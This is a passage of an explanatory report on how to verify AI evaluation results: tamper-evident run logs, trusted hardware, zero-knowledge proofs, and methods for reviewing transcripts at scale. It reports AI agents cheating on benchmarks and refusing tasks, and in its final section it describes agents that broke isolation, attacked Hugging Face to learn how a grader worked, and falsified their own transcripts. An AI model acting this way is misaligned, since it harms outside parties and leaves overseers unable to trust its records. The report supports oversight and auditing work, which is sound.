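A *consistency proof* shows that a later tree contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the verifier saved the root when the log held six runs. That root was the hash of h1234 and h56. To show that the eight-run tree extends the old one, the log supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The verifier hashes h1234 with h56 to get the old root. The verifier then hashes h56 with h78, and h1234 with the result, to get the new root. If the developer had deleted run 2, h1234 would have changed, and it would be practically impossible to find hashes that produced both roots.

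Neither kind of proof gives the verifier a list of runs. An inclusion proof for run 3 is valid even if the verifier doesn't know that run 2 exists. But the log's signature covers the number of entries as well as the root, so a verifier can ask for all eight entries and recompute the root from them.

### Logging a run from start to finish

For evaluation runs, the procedure could work like this:

1. Before a run starts, the harness sends the log an entry with a run number, the time, the name of the test, its purpose (development or final) and the planned number of attempts. The entry also contains commitments to the model's files, the harness with its prompts, and the grader.
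2. The log adds the entry and returns a signed receipt. The harness won't start without one.
3. When the run ends, for whatever reason, the harness sends another entry with the same run number, the reason, the number of attempts completed, and commitments to the scores and transcripts.
4. Every hour, the log publishes its new root and sends it to outside organisations.
5. Later, a verifier chooses entries to inspect. The developer opens them by handing over the files, the random values and the inclusion proofs.

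With two entries for each run, a million runs would need proofs of 21 hashes instead of 20.

The start entry makes abandoned runs visible. In the hypothetical case, the log would show that the developer started three hacking tests, each with 300 planned attempts, and finished only one test. A verifier could ask the developer to open run 2, and would find the old prompt and the 70% result. The developer might refuse, but the verifier would still know which run to ask for.

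Each run's transcripts should have their own Merkle tree, so the developer can reveal some of them without revealing the rest. The verifier should choose which ones to see, and only after the developer has committed to all of them. Suppose a run has 300 attempts, and the developer relabelled 30 successes as failures before committing. A random sample of 20 attempts has an 89% chance of including at least one of those 30, which the verifier could catch by regrading the sample. If the developer chose the sample, it could leave out all 30.

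Deciding which parts of an entry to leave readable is harder. Valsorda calls designing the entry the most important part of deploying a log. If the developer seals everything, the public sees only how many runs there were. If the entries name the model and the test, competitors learn what the developer is about to release and what it is worried about. Code names would be a reasonable compromise, as they would for a register of variants on Chatbot Arena.

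Building the log is fairly easy. Valsorda added one to his directory in fewer than 500 lines of code, using existing libraries. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, from the internet standards body IETF, already describes a general service that records signed statements about software and issues receipts. Mih (2026) has drafted a specification, not yet a standard, for logs whose operator also writes the entries and sends signed roots to outsiders. A developer would probably choose this arrangement for its own runs.

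### Different histories for different readers

A dishonest log operator could keep two trees. The developer might show a regulator the tree with all eight runs and show its customers another that leaves out run 2. Each tree would pass every inclusion and consistency check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users of their system have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

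Newer logs deal with this problem by using *witnesses*, independent organisations that each remember the last root they saw from a log. When the log sends a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is valid. Readers then reject any root without enough signatures, as the specification *tlog cosignature* recommends. A witness that had signed the tree with run 2 would refuse to sign the one without it.

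A witness's signature shows only that the witness has not received a conflicting history of the log. Such a history could still exist, as a contributor to the developer mailing list for Sigsum, another log system, pointed out. In another message on that list, a contributor warned that if two groups of readers rely on entirely separate sets of witnesses, the log can show each group a different tree without anyone noticing. The regulator and the customers therefore need to use the same list of witnesses.

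The number of signatures required also affects how many dishonest witnesses it takes to support two conflicting histories. If a root needs signatures from *t* of *n* witnesses, two conflicting roots need 2*t* signatures between them, so at least 2*t* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. If three of five must sign, one dishonest witness could be enough. If four of five must sign, it would take three, but the log couldn't publish a valid root while two witnesses were offline.

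### What the log cannot detect

Witnesses don't read the entries. They can confirm that the log has kept everything it received, but not that it received everything or that the entries are true.

| What the developer does | What the log reveals |
|---|---|
| Deletes the entry for run 2 | The new root is inconsistent with the old one |
| Edits a transcript after the run | The transcript doesn't match its commitment when the developer opens it |
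| Stops a run and reports nothing more | A start entry has no matching end entry |
| Loses or withholds a file | Nobody can open the entry, but the reason is unclear |
| Never registers a run | Nothing |
| Registers one model and tests another | Nothing |
| Alters a transcript before committing to it | Nothing |

Even the detectable actions are discovered only if somebody checks the log, and Valsorda writes that such logs are "useless without monitoring". Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes between checking that the operator runs the log correctly and checking that its entries are safe to rely on. Standard software can check the operation of any log, but checking the entries requires outside knowledge. For example, the owner of google.com knows which certificates it ordered. Nobody outside an AI company knows which evaluations it ran, so the closest equivalent to the website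 owner is the engineer who started run 2 and can check whether it appears in the public log. Similarly, an employee alerted the FDA to the problems at Able Laboratories.

Certificate Transparency's answer to missing entries doesn't carry over to evaluations. Its designers expect browsers to reject certificates that aren't in a log, which gives authorities a strong reason to log them all. A regulator could similarly reject any evaluation score that has no start entry. But unlike a rejected certificate, an unlogged run is still useful to the developer, who sees its result. The engineer could try both prompts in secret, see that the new one gives a lower score, and then register a single flawless run.

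Compulsory registration would still make it harder to benefit from luck. In the earlier example, ten runs instead of one raised the chance of at least one score below the threshold from about 12% to about 71%. If the developer may register only one run and must do so before it starts, secret practice runs with the same set-up don't raise the chance above about 12%, because the registered run's score is independent of theirs.

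The developer could get around this by completing ten runs in secret, registering the lowest-scoring one as if it were about to start, and submitting its transcripts a few hours later. To make this harder, the log could send a new random string with each receipt. The harness would hide that string in the simulated servers as the secret for the model to find, so older transcripts would contain the wrong string. The developer could replace the string throughout the old files, but that would be forgery, which is much harder to explain away than an unreported run.

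### Numbered calls and computing records

A gateway, which is a server that passes every request to the model and numbers each one in sequence, could help expose unregistered runs. If each hacking attempt takes 40 requests, the third run accounts for 12,000 requests and the two abandoned runs for another 8,400. If the developer showed a verifier only the third run, 8,400 numbers would be unexplained.

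Staff also use a new model for many other things, so the developer could attribute the 8,400 requests to ordinary work. The gateway would therefore have to store a commitment to each request, so that a verifier could open a random sample. If the 8,400 requests were among a million unexplained ones, a sample of 500 would contain about four of them. The bigger problem is that the developer has the model's files and can run another copy that isn't connected to the gateway. A gateway provides better evidence when an outside company hosts the only copy the testers can use.

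A second copy still needs computing power, so a verifier can compare the run register with the developer's computing records. Totals are too imprecise for this comparison. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, so a 1% accounting error could conceal more than 1,400 runs of 50 chip-hours each.

Records of individual jobs are more useful. The scheduler, the program that assigns work to the chips, can record who started each job, when, and which program it ran. A verifier can search for jobs that loaded the tested model but don't match any run in the register. This could catch runs that engineers forgot to register or hid on their own. But a developer determined to hide a run could falsify the scheduler's records, disguise the run as part of a training job, or rent computers elsewhere. If a separate cloud provider keeps the job records and logs their hashes every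 day, the developer would need that provider's help to remove a job from the records afterwards.

### Attestable audits in trusted hardware

Trusted hardware mainly helps prevent false log entries. A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The hardware computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. Outsiders can check the signature to find out which program ran.

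*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that runs evaluations in such an environment. The developer supplies the model and the auditor supplies the test, both encrypted so that neither can see the other's material. The environment runs the test, signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, test code and data to the result, and publishes the statement in a public log. If the developer later serves the model from the same kind of environment, customers can check that their answers come from the model that was tested.

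With this design, the developer can't register one model and test another, because the environment hashes the model it runs. The developer also can't change the answers before the environment calculates the score. If the auditor wrote the test and kept it secret, the developer can't practise on it. That last protection doesn't apply when the developer runs its own tests, as developers do for most dangerous capabilities.

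The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which used ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run language models. The researchers used a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, so that it would fit into memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
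|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a factor of 21.7, but that compares the processor without an enclave to the GPU. Adding the enclave roughly doubled the processor's cost. The lower MMLU score comes mainly from compressing the model and giving it less room for text, so an auditor may be testing something weaker than the model on sale.

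The enclave's speed is a bigger problem than its price. If each of the 300 hacking attempts used 50,000 tokens, the evaluation would cost $870 and take 94 days in the enclave, compared with $18 and 21 hours on the GPU. Using several enclaves at once would reduce the time. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to a factor of about five, but when they wrote, this protection didn't extend across several GPUs working together, which very large models need.

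The system also has gaps that faster chips wouldn't fix. Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype was Amazon, and the paper cites several successful attacks on trusted hardware from other makers. Users could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and choose which result to trust, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the test.

The researchers also exclude attacks that only block communication, so a developer that controls the machine's network connection might be able to keep an unwelcome result out of the log. Logging the start of each run would expose this, because the start entry would have no matching end entry.

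Finally, the environment publishes only one overall result. A verifier couldn't use that result to find broken tasks or the kind of cheating METR discovered by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's transcripts. The environment could also publish a commitment to the transcripts and let the verifier inspect a sample later.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs or relying on trust in a chip maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to verify test scores while keeping the model's weights secret. Each proof shows that a model with a particular hash gives a particular output for a particular input. A reader can check all the proofs for a test and work out the score.

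Producing one proof for a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte key file, while checking it took less than three seconds. Each token a language model writes needs a separate proof, so proving a 100-token answer would take 77 hours unless several machines shared the work. The Llama model in the enclave prototype has about 32,000 times as many parameters as the model tested here.

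South and colleagues acknowledged that the method was not yet practical for frontier models. To reduce the work, they suggested that a company could answer users immediately and produce proofs only when someone challenged an answer. Their figures date from 2024, and newer methods may require much less computation. However, in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues described the approach as orders of magnitude slower than trusted hardware.

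Even a free and instant proof would not reveal hidden runs. It shows that some model achieves the stated score on the test, which would still be true if the developer had tested 27 variants and proved the result of only one.

### Use by frontier developers

Append-only logs of evaluation runs do not seem to be normal practice among AI developers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the outside checks that frontier developers used at the end of 2025, mainly evaluations by organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, and security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2. It does not include such logs among these checks. A month later, Brundage and colleagues judged that tamper-revealing logs across a company's whole infrastructure were not yet feasible, which also suggests that such logs are not in normal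 use. Neither source identifies a frontier developer that uses an append-only log for its evaluations, but one could be keeping a log privately.

A log of only evaluation runs would be a much smaller project than the infrastructure-wide system Brundage and colleagues had in mind. A developer could begin with start and end entries, an hourly root and a few outside witnesses, without changing the hardware its models run on. If the developer already keeps a private log, sending the roots to someone outside the company would be enough to stop it from quietly rewriting the entries those roots cover.

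## Reading thousands of transcripts at the UK AI Security Institute

An append-only log can prove that an archive of transcripts is unaltered, but someone still has to examine the transcripts. In October 2025, UK AISI published a study of 6,390 transcripts from its own hacking tests. One model refused the task in about 30% of its attempts, which its score alone did not show.

### Nine models and 71 tasks

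The transcripts came from nine models that two developers had released between February 2024 and May 2025. UK AISI labelled the models A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, by developer and release date, without naming them. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 private tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level. Each task required the model to find a secret string, called a flag, by attacking a computer service or analysing a program.

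The harness gave each model a Linux computer with tools for running commands, analysing programs and submitting flags. A model could submit any number of guesses. An attempt ended when the model submitted the right flag, filled its context window or had used 2.5 million tokens. If the model replied without using a tool, the harness prompted it to continue.

The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. To check how the models got these scores, staff first read a selection of failed attempts at ten of the tasks. They then used programs to count the messages, tool calls and tokens in all 6,390 transcripts. Finally, they searched for telltale phrases and had another language model label the messages in a small subset.

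### What the scores had hidden

While reading the transcripts, staff noticed that B4 often refused tasks. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed these refusals into the tool for submitting flags. The harness treated each refusal as a wrong guess and let the attempt continue. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

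| Problem | How often it appeared |
|---|---|
| The phrase "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" | 30% of B4's transcripts, 10% of B5's |
| A warning about the developer's usage policy | 31% of B5's transcripts |
| Replies that used no tool | More than 25% of messages from B1, B2 and B3 |
| Claims that the task was impossible, requests for more information, or instructions to the user | 20–60% of messages from B1, B2 and B3, in a scanned subset of failed attempts |
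| Hardly any use of the reasoning mode, although testers had set it to "high" | A3 and A4 |
| Tool calls that the software couldn't read | Negligible |

Some models wrote long messages when they gave up on a task. One from A1 began "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration".

The effect of the refusals on B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks, because UK AISI counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. If B4 refused 30% of the time at random, it still made about seven real attempts at each task, and the refusals would matter only on tasks it rarely solved. But if it refused every attempt at 30% of the tasks, UK AISI learned nothing about its ability on 21 of the 71.

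The evidence points towards the second pattern. UK AISI charted one failed attempt by each model at each of ten tasks that no model had solved. In seven of its ten attempts, B4 hardly used the command line or Python. If B4 refused at random 30% of the time, there would be only about a 1% chance of seven or more such attempts out of ten.

B4's score therefore measures what the model did under this prompt, which may be much less than it could do for an attacker who found a way around the refusals. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it hadn't attempted. The problems with B1, B2 and B3 are harder to interpret. A different prompt might have kept these models working, or they might have had no other approaches to try. UK AISI didn't rerun the tests to find out.

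The methods also gave different results for B5. The phrase search found refusals in 10% of its transcripts, while the language-model labels showed almost none. Both results can be right, because the labelling covered only a subset of tasks and UK AISI reported refusals as a share of messages, not transcripts. But anyone who saw only the labels would have thought B5 was unaffected.

### Building a refusal scanner

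UK AISI had only spot-checked the labels in its study, which it listed as one of the study's limitations. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a more careful procedure in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They came from UK AISI, METR, several research institutions and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI contributed lessons from its own search for cheating, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

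The procedure centres on a *scanner*, a program that searches transcripts for a given feature. A scanner may look for fixed phrases or pass each transcript to a language model with instructions. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the procedure with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that UK AISI developed with the company Meridian Labs. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes several ready-made scanners that come with Scout, including one for refusals and one for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* explains that the tool can also read transcripts from software other than Inspect.

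In their main example, the researchers ran Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and got unexpectedly low scores. They wanted to know whether something had gone wrong with the test.

To prepare the data, the researchers collected the logs in one database, removed empty and incomplete runs, and checked that every combination of model and test had the same number of attempts. This makes sense for a study of refusals, but a verifier should count the incomplete runs before removing them, since this step would remove the two aborted runs in the hypothetical hacking test.

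**Defining the feature.** The researchers read some low-scoring transcripts and saw that models had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed refusals in other words. They therefore defined four categories:

- no refusal
- partial refusal, in which the model objects but makes real progress
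- indirect refusal, in which it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, in which it refuses persistently and never tries

**Building the scanner.** A language model read each transcript, chose a category, and explained its choice by citing particular messages. It read whole transcripts because the model being evaluated may refuse at first and comply later. UK AISI's earlier study had found it more reliable to check each message separately, but that study was looking for single statements. The researchers tried their scanner on ten transcripts and then on 20. It sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified the prompt.

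**Comparing the scanner with human labels.** Someone then has to label a set of transcripts by hand. Dubois and colleagues advise drawing this set from every category, including transcripts in which the scanner found nothing, to catch what it misses. Ideally, labellers should not see the scanner's answers. If the feature is a matter of judgement, such as harmfulness, several people should label each transcript. One researcher did all the labelling for refusals.

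The comparison's two main figures are *precision*, the share of flagged transcripts that have the feature, and *recall*, the share of transcripts with the feature that the scanner flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The refusal scanner's F1 score was 0.998 for detecting whether a refusal had occurred, and it chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time.

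The comparison also showed that the definitions missed one behaviour. Some models had abandoned a task, saying that it was unsolvable or that the computer was broken. The researchers added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and reran the scanner on the labelled set.

**Reporting the errors.** The paper prints the scanner's full instructions, so others can reuse and test them. Its account of the errors is less careful. It names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but credits the scores to Sonnet 4. It describes the labelled set as 400 transcripts and also as 25% of the dataset, but 25% of the 1,247 transcripts in the database is about 312. It gives no new score for the revised scanner. Even a good score on the labelled transcripts would prove little, because the researchers had already seen them when they revised the definition. A verifier would want the number of misses and false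 alarms in each category, measured on labelled transcripts not used in the revision.

### Faults found in shared logs

UK AISI kept its 6,390 transcripts private. Some researchers publish theirs, which lets other people look for faults that don't show up in the scores. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, and the researchers published all the logs.

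They also examined 2,184 of the transcripts, about a tenth of the total, using Transluce's tool Docent. The most serious fault was in the airline tasks of τ-Bench, half of which Kirgis and colleagues later found to be defective. The researchers had used an agent from the test's official code, which came with worked examples for the model to imitate, and some of these examples were questions from the test itself. They discovered this after spending about $1,000 on the affected runs, and discarded the results. They believe they might have reported inflated scores without log analysis.

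On three other tests, many failed attempts had met an obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package. The share was 56% on AssistantBench (web research), 44% on SciCode (scientific programming) and 40% on CORE-Bench (reproducing published research). The researchers acknowledge that these figures don't show how many attempts would otherwise have succeeded. Under the scanner's instructions for AssistantBench, an obstacle also counted only if the attempt gave no final answer, so successful attempts could hardly ever be recorded as having met one.

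In eight cases, an agent came across the answer to its task online, either in the published test data or in a research paper. In at least two of these cases, the agent continued without using the answer, so a scanner that flagged every agent that saw an answer as cheating would have been wrong about them.

The leaderboard's own team found these faults, but outsiders have also found faults in other people's logs. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, examined 364 transcripts from the top entry on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The entrant's software had given the model files of notes, which clearly contained the correct answer for two tasks. When the researchers replaced the results of every attempt that mentioned the files with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the score fell from 81.8%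 to 71.7%, which would have moved the entry from first place to 14th. Only those two tasks are clear cases, so the true correction could be smaller.

Stein and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania also found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%), about four times as much as earlier audits had found. CAISI had reported that models solved a task by cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs and 0.1% of its logs from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because Stein and colleagues counted only successful runs and the two groups used different collections of transcripts. Still, a second search with a different tool can find more cheating.

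### How many transcripts to read

Suppose a fault occurs in a share *p* of the transcripts in a large archive. If a verifier reads *n* transcripts chosen at random, the chance that none of them contains the fault is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share with the fault | Example | Chance that 100 random transcripts include none | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | B4's refusals, among its own transcripts | Practically zero | 9 |
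| 3.3% | The same refusals, among all 6,390 | 3% | 89 |
| 0.3% | CAISI's figure for cheating on Cybench | 74% | 998 |
| 0.1% | CAISI's figure for SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the fault rate when a sample contains no faults. If 100 random transcripts show no fault, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which there is a 5% chance of drawing such a sample. Solving (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%, which is up to 190 transcripts in UK AISI's archive. For other sample sizes, the bound is approximately 3 divided by *n*.

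This bound applies to the archive as a whole. A random sample of 100 would contain only about 11 transcripts from each of the nine models, and even if all 11 from one model are clean, the upper bound for that model is still 24%. A verifier who wants to clear each model individually needs a separate sample from each.

The calculation also assumes that readers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they notice it only half the time, the upper bound from 100 apparently clean transcripts doubles to about 6%, or about 380 of the 6,390. The calculation also fails if the developer picks the sample, or if reviewers read only failed attempts, as UK AISI did in its first step. Reading failed attempts was a sensible way to look for refusals, but it would miss successful cheating, which would be among the passes.

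### When most alarms are false

A scanner can cover the whole archive, but it makes mistakes. If it flags a share *s* of true cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of clean transcripts, the share of its flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The table assumes that *s* is 95% and *f* is 2%.

| Share with the fault | True cases in 6,390 | Cases found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
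|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,917 | 1,821 | 89 | 95% |
| 3% | 192 | 182 | 124 | 59% |
| 0.3% | 19 | 18 | 127 | 12% |

The scanner is equally accurate in each row. When the fault is rare, clean transcripts outnumber faulty ones by so much that even a small error rate produces seven false alarms for every true case. Reporting all 145 alarms as cheating would overstate the amount of cheating almost eightfold.

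An F1 score from a labelled set can hide this problem, because it depends on how common the feature is in that set. Suppose half the labelled transcripts contain refusals, and the scanner makes as many false alarms as misses. An F1 score of 0.998 then means that it wrongly flags 0.2% of clean transcripts. If a fault appears in only 0.3% of transcripts, that scanner would still raise about 13 false alarms for 19 true cases. Such a low error rate is also hard to confirm. If a check of 400 clean transcripts found no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or nearly 50 false alarms in the archive.

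The usual remedy is for people to read every flagged transcript, which here means reading 145 instead of 6,390. CAISI did this for the cheating it reported. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) also describes ways to reduce errors before the human check. Three language models reviewed each transcript, and CAISI reported only cases with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10. The models also received each task's intended solution, which CAISI says made them better at spotting shortcuts. If three scanners made independent errors at the 2% rate, counting only transcripts that at least two flagged would cut the 127 false alarms to about eight. Language models probably tend to misread the same passages, so the real improvement would be smaller.

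Human checks of the flagged transcripts don't show what the scanner missed. Kapoor and colleagues checked between 31 and 49 flagged transcripts for each of three scanners and found precision of 87%, 94% and 100%. They didn't measure recall, because missed cases are much harder to find in long transcripts. In the example of the rare fault, the scanner leaves 6,245 transcripts unflagged. If a verifier read 300 of these and found no faults, as many as 62 cases could still remain, more than three times as many as the scanner found.

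### Can anyone review an archive this large?

Many of UK AISI's transcripts contained more than 10,000 words. If the average were 10,000, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours to read the whole archive, or more than two years of full-time work. CAISI also considered it infeasible to have people read every transcript from its own tests.

Scanners make it affordable to check every transcript. UK AISI paid about £30 to scan 90 failed attempts for one feature. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per feature, and probably less because successful attempts tend to be shorter. Running ten scanners on every transcript would cost about £21,000 (roughly $28,000), compared with the $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues spent producing their transcripts. Scanners also apply the same instructions to every transcript, although their answers can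 vary when they scan the same transcript again.

The main objection to scanners is that they mostly find what someone thought to look for. UK AISI noticed B4's refusals by reading transcripts and plotting their lengths, and designed its scans afterwards. In the Cybench example, the first scanner missed refusals because the researchers hadn't thought of all the ways a model might word them. A scanner can also check only the text it receives. UK AISI's scanner didn't process the models' private reasoning or tool calls, so it could not have detected a plan to cheat that appeared only there.

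Broader instructions partly answer this objection. The scanner for the airline tasks looked for cheating in general, including the use of leaked answers, and the log analysis found a leak that the researchers hadn't known about. CAISI gave its reviewers an "other" category for unlisted kinds of cheating. Stein and colleagues' tool, Meerkat, groups similar transcripts and has an agent compare them, so it can find faults that no single transcript reveals.

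But broad searches are less reliable when the true cases are rare. In one experiment, Stein and colleagues hid six related requests, which together would help someone carry out a cyberattack, among about 600 harmless ones. Meerkat ranked the harmful transcripts better than chance in one of ten runs at the lowest reasoning effort and in five of ten at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. This is harder than finding refusals, because each request looks harmless by itself. The result still shows that one scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that an archive contains no such requests.

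Whether a review of thousands of transcripts is meaningful depends on what the reviewer wants to claim. The review can show that a fault exists or estimate how common a known fault is. Showing that an archive contains no serious faults is much harder, even with more scanners.

| Method | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts that look suspicious | This fault happened, and this is how | How often it happens |
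| Reading a random sample in full | Faults that readers would recognise affect at most a certain share | No transcript has a rare fault |
| Counting messages, tool calls and errors | Exact totals for the whole archive | Why a total is unusual |
| Searching for a phrase | How many transcripts contain it | How many contain the same idea in other words |
| Running a scanner with known error rates | Roughly what share has the fault | That a particular flagged transcript has it |
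| Running a scanner and reading every flagged transcript | At least this many cases exist | No others exist |

To estimate the share from a scanner's results, a reviewer has to correct for the scanner's errors. If the scanner flags a share *a* of the archive, the estimate is *p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). In the middle row of the false-alarm table, the scanner flags 306 of 6,390 transcripts, or 4.8%, and the formula gives the correct 3%. But the estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the reviewer believed that rate was 1% instead of 2%, the estimate would be 4.0%, and if they believed it was 3%, the estimate would be 1.9%. Reviewers who have to work quickly after an incident may not have time to measure these rates.

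The hypothetical hacking test is small enough to avoid most of these problems. Its third run has 300 transcripts of 10,000 words each, which one person could read in about five weeks.

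## The outside review of transcripts from OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the test's automatic grader worked. OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

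OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse what the agents had done. The reviewers had to work almost entirely from records because they couldn't run the main model and OpenAI's monitoring had not alerted its staff during the attack.

### Six days at OpenAI's offices

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether the agents hid their actions. The reviewers could interview staff and request data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems.

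The original plan was a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited the reviewers back twice, and their evidence grew each time.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the agents' message board | State of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | A better grasp of the agents' reasoning, but most of the activity missing |
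| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Most messages matched to their authors; falsified records discovered |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Reassembled, they came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", including mentions of Hugging Face's systems and of the vulnerabilities that the agents used. That search is a sensible way to find out how a break-in happened. But even if OpenAI didn't mean to hide anything, a reviewer who received only these transcripts couldn't tell what share of the activity they covered or what the other agents were doing.

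On 3 August, the reviewers asked for broader data. They also offered to publish without it, as long as they could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying it would need much more time to put together all the data.

During the second visit, the reviewers measured how much of the activity the transcripts covered. They drew 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the 285 transcripts for the agents that had written them. They matched only three messages to an agent. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and matched six. It then repeated the search with about 300 messages about the attack and matched 25%. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

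In their draft of 7 August, the reviewers warned that they might be missing important events. Five days later, OpenAI invited them back to see a fuller set of transcripts.

The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for the message board's name in two models' ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July. It overlapped with the old set, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts. Anyone with access to OpenAI's archive could repeat this search and compare the results, which would be much harder if the search had used a long list of intrusion indicators. The reviewers did not have that access, so they still had to check whether the set was complete.

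With the wider set, the reviewers could identify most of the messages' writers and readers, which let them reconstruct the agents' joint projects. A word they had taken for the name of a project phase turned out to be the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. The reviewers also found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

Greenblatt wrote on X that the reviewers learned all of this only on the third visit, and understood much of it only on its final day. Cotra (2026) says in *the hugging face attack surprised me* that they discovered the falsified records on the second-to-last day. If the review had ended after the planned two days, its readers would not have learned about the falsified records.

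Missing files were probably not the only reason for the delay. At the rate METR later found, about 21 of the first 285 transcripts would have had falsified parts. Unless OpenAI's selection happened to leave most of those out, the reviewers had examples for two weeks, which their earlier scan for deception had missed.

### Tracing 100 messages

On the third visit, the reviewers repeated their check with the larger set. They randomly selected 100 messages from the week of 7 to 13 July, excluding file fragments, and had an AI model search every transcript for the action that posted each one.

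| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| The transcripts contain the action that posted the message | 93 |
| METR identified the agent but not the action | 6 |
| METR found no agent | 1 |

(METR's detailed breakdown of the six adds up to seven, so it seems to have counted one message twice.)

Some of the six messages were written after the agent's transcript ended, and others during periods lost from the record when an agent's sandbox restarted. Most of the transcripts were missing a little activity for one of these reasons. METR therefore reports both that the agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the messages on the board and that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of what those agents did there.

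Both figures are reasonable, though a sample of 100 leaves some doubt. The 95% interval for 93 successes out of 100 is 86% to 97%. METR made a separate estimate based on the restarts, which put the loss from that cause at 3–4%.

The check works because the messages and the transcripts came from different sources. If OpenAI had left out an agent's transcript, the agent's messages would still have been on the board, but no transcript in the set would have matched them. In an ordinary evaluation, a run register is meant to reveal missing transcripts in the same way. Here the agents created a substitute for a register by breaking the rules, and a verifier can't count on that happening again.

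The AI model that did the tracing could also make mistakes. In the earlier check, it had missed half of the matches that OpenAI later found. Missed matches make a set of transcripts look less complete than it is, so they would not have helped OpenAI. False matches would have made the set look more complete, but they are less likely when the model has to identify the action that posted a particular text.

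The 90% figure covers one message board in one week. It excludes agents that never used the board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, including on outside services. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same internal system. METR considers this estimate plausible but did not examine it carefully.

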